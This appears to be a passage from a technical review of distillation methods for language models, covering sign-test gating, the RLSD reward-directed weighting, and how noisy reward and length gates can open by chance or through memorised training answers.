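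| Method | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 42.9% |
| Sign test, comparison fixed at the initial student | 34.5% |
| Sign test, comparison recomputed every round | 52.6% |
| No sign test, comparison recomputed every round | 0.0% |

Recomputing the comparison added 18 points with the sign test in place. Without the sign test, none of the 10,560 test responses was correct, and all of them had between 5 and 13 tokens. The average training response fell from about 1,750 tokens at the start to 281 at round 40, rose to 1,520 at round 60, then fell to 30 at round 100 and six by round 180. Entropy rose from 0.25 to 2.14 by round 60, then fell almost to zero.

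In an appendix, Fang and colleagues explain why the ungated loop is unstable. They prove that, for small steps, the average ungated update follows the gradient that increases the KL divergence between student and base. Training therefore pushes the student away from its base, whether or not this improves its answers. The divergence can grow because the student chooses tokens that are unlikely under the base, or because it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. The first may explain why entropy rises early in training, and the second why it later falls.

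Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The base gives each a probability of 0.5, the student gives A 0.6, and the teacher gives A 0.8. With a step size of 1, the ungated updates raise the student's probability for A to 0.62, 0.65, 0.68 and so on towards one. With the sign test, the updates stop after seven steps, when the student's probability reaches 0.82 and exceeds the teacher's.

If the student had started at 0.4, the ungated loop would have driven A towards zero. The sign test would have blocked every update and left the student at 0.4, so it can stop a wrong change from growing but cannot reverse one. A student can still become more accurate than its teacher overall, even though it cannot go far past the teacher on any one token. In another pairing, a student with 8 billion weights reached 76.1 per cent, while its teacher scored 73.8.

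The ungated run also removed the teacher, so it does not show how much the exact form of the test matters. On the initial student's responses, the test removed 59 per cent of the total update size for mathematical tokens and 69 per cent for stylistic ones. A gate that blocked as many updates at random would show whether blocking alone helps. In the two-token example, a random gate would only slow the runaway.

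### Taking the direction from a reward

A method can also set the direction of every update by checking the response's answer, so a bad teacher can't reverse it. Yang and colleagues, who found that students trained on worked solutions begin to cite them, do this in RLSD. As in GRPO, training makes a response's tokens more or less likely depending on its reward relative to its group. The self-teacher, which sees the correct final answer, changes only how much each token counts.

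In a successful response, a token's weight is the teacher's probability divided by the student's. In an unsuccessful one, it is the student's probability divided by the teacher's. The method limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2. In the earlier derivative example, the student wrongly wrote 12 with probability 0.5, and the teacher gave that token 0.05. The ratio is 10, so the weight is capped at 1.2, and the wrong value is penalized more than the correct steps before it. The weight is always positive, so even a collapsed teacher could not make the method reward a response that failed the answer check.

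RLSD averaged 56.2 per cent on five tests that combine images and reasoning, compared with 53.9 for GRPO and 52.5 for ordinary self-distillation. Self-distillation ran with a learning rate ten times higher, so comparing it with RLSD is not entirely fair.

The reported settings also gave the teacher very little influence. Yang and colleagues mixed its weights equally with GRPO's uniform ones at the start, so it could change a token's weight by at most 10 per cent. They reduced its share to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The method was plain GRPO after that, so the stability of the last 150 steps is evidence about GRPO rather than about a self-teacher. A gain of 2.3 points from such a small early change is surprising, and repeated runs would help to show how much of it was chance.

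Yang and colleagues argue that RLSD prevents the student from picking up traces of the hidden answer. The fixed signs limit this, but each token's weight still depends on that answer. Changing these weights changes the direction of the combined update to the model, so a small amount of information could still get through.

The direction is also only as reliable as the answer check. If the reward came from a majority vote, the most common answer would set the direction even if it was wrong.

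### What a gate does not catch

A noisy measurement can open a gate when nothing has improved. Suppose a student's true success rate has stopped rising at 0.80, and the last refresh recorded exactly that level. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the next five-step average must exceed 0.85. The table shows how often this happens by luck, in one check and in the 34 checks that fit into 170 steps:

| Typical noise in the average | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing at least one of 34 |
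|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 0.03 | 5% | 81% |

Guo and colleagues estimated the noise at about 0.02 and set the threshold at two and a half times that. But five steps contain 320 responses, which at a success rate of 0.80 would give noise of 0.022 even if they were independent. The true noise may be higher, because each question contributes four responses that tend to succeed or fail together.

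The recorded level is also a noisy average. If its noise is 0.02 as well, the chance of at least one lucky refresh in 34 checks rises from 19 to about 36 per cent. A lucky refresh then records a level that is too high, which makes the next refresh harder and can keep the teacher from changing.

A drop in the success rate is much easier to catch. If the rate falls to 0.78 and the noise is 0.02, the student has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing any of the 34 checks. But if the success rate stays at 0.80 while the student's text becomes more random, the reward condition is no harder to pass than before.

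The length condition can also fail, because it compares the longest response with the average. That ratio can reveal a few runaway responses early on, but it falls again when most responses become too long. In the chemistry run with a refresh every two steps, the average response came so close to the maximum length that the longest could be at most 1.2 times the average, well below the limit of 3.2. The length condition would have allowed a refresh then, so only the reward condition could have stopped it.

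The reward is measured on the training questions, so memorising their answers can also open the gate. The biology set has only 450 training questions, and the student trains on each about 11 times in 300 steps. Its training reward could therefore keep rising while its accuracy on new questions falls. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the decline on tool use, where the student trains on most of the 3,544 examples only once or twice. Measuring the reward on separate questions would stop memorised answers from opening the gate, but it would require generating extra responses.
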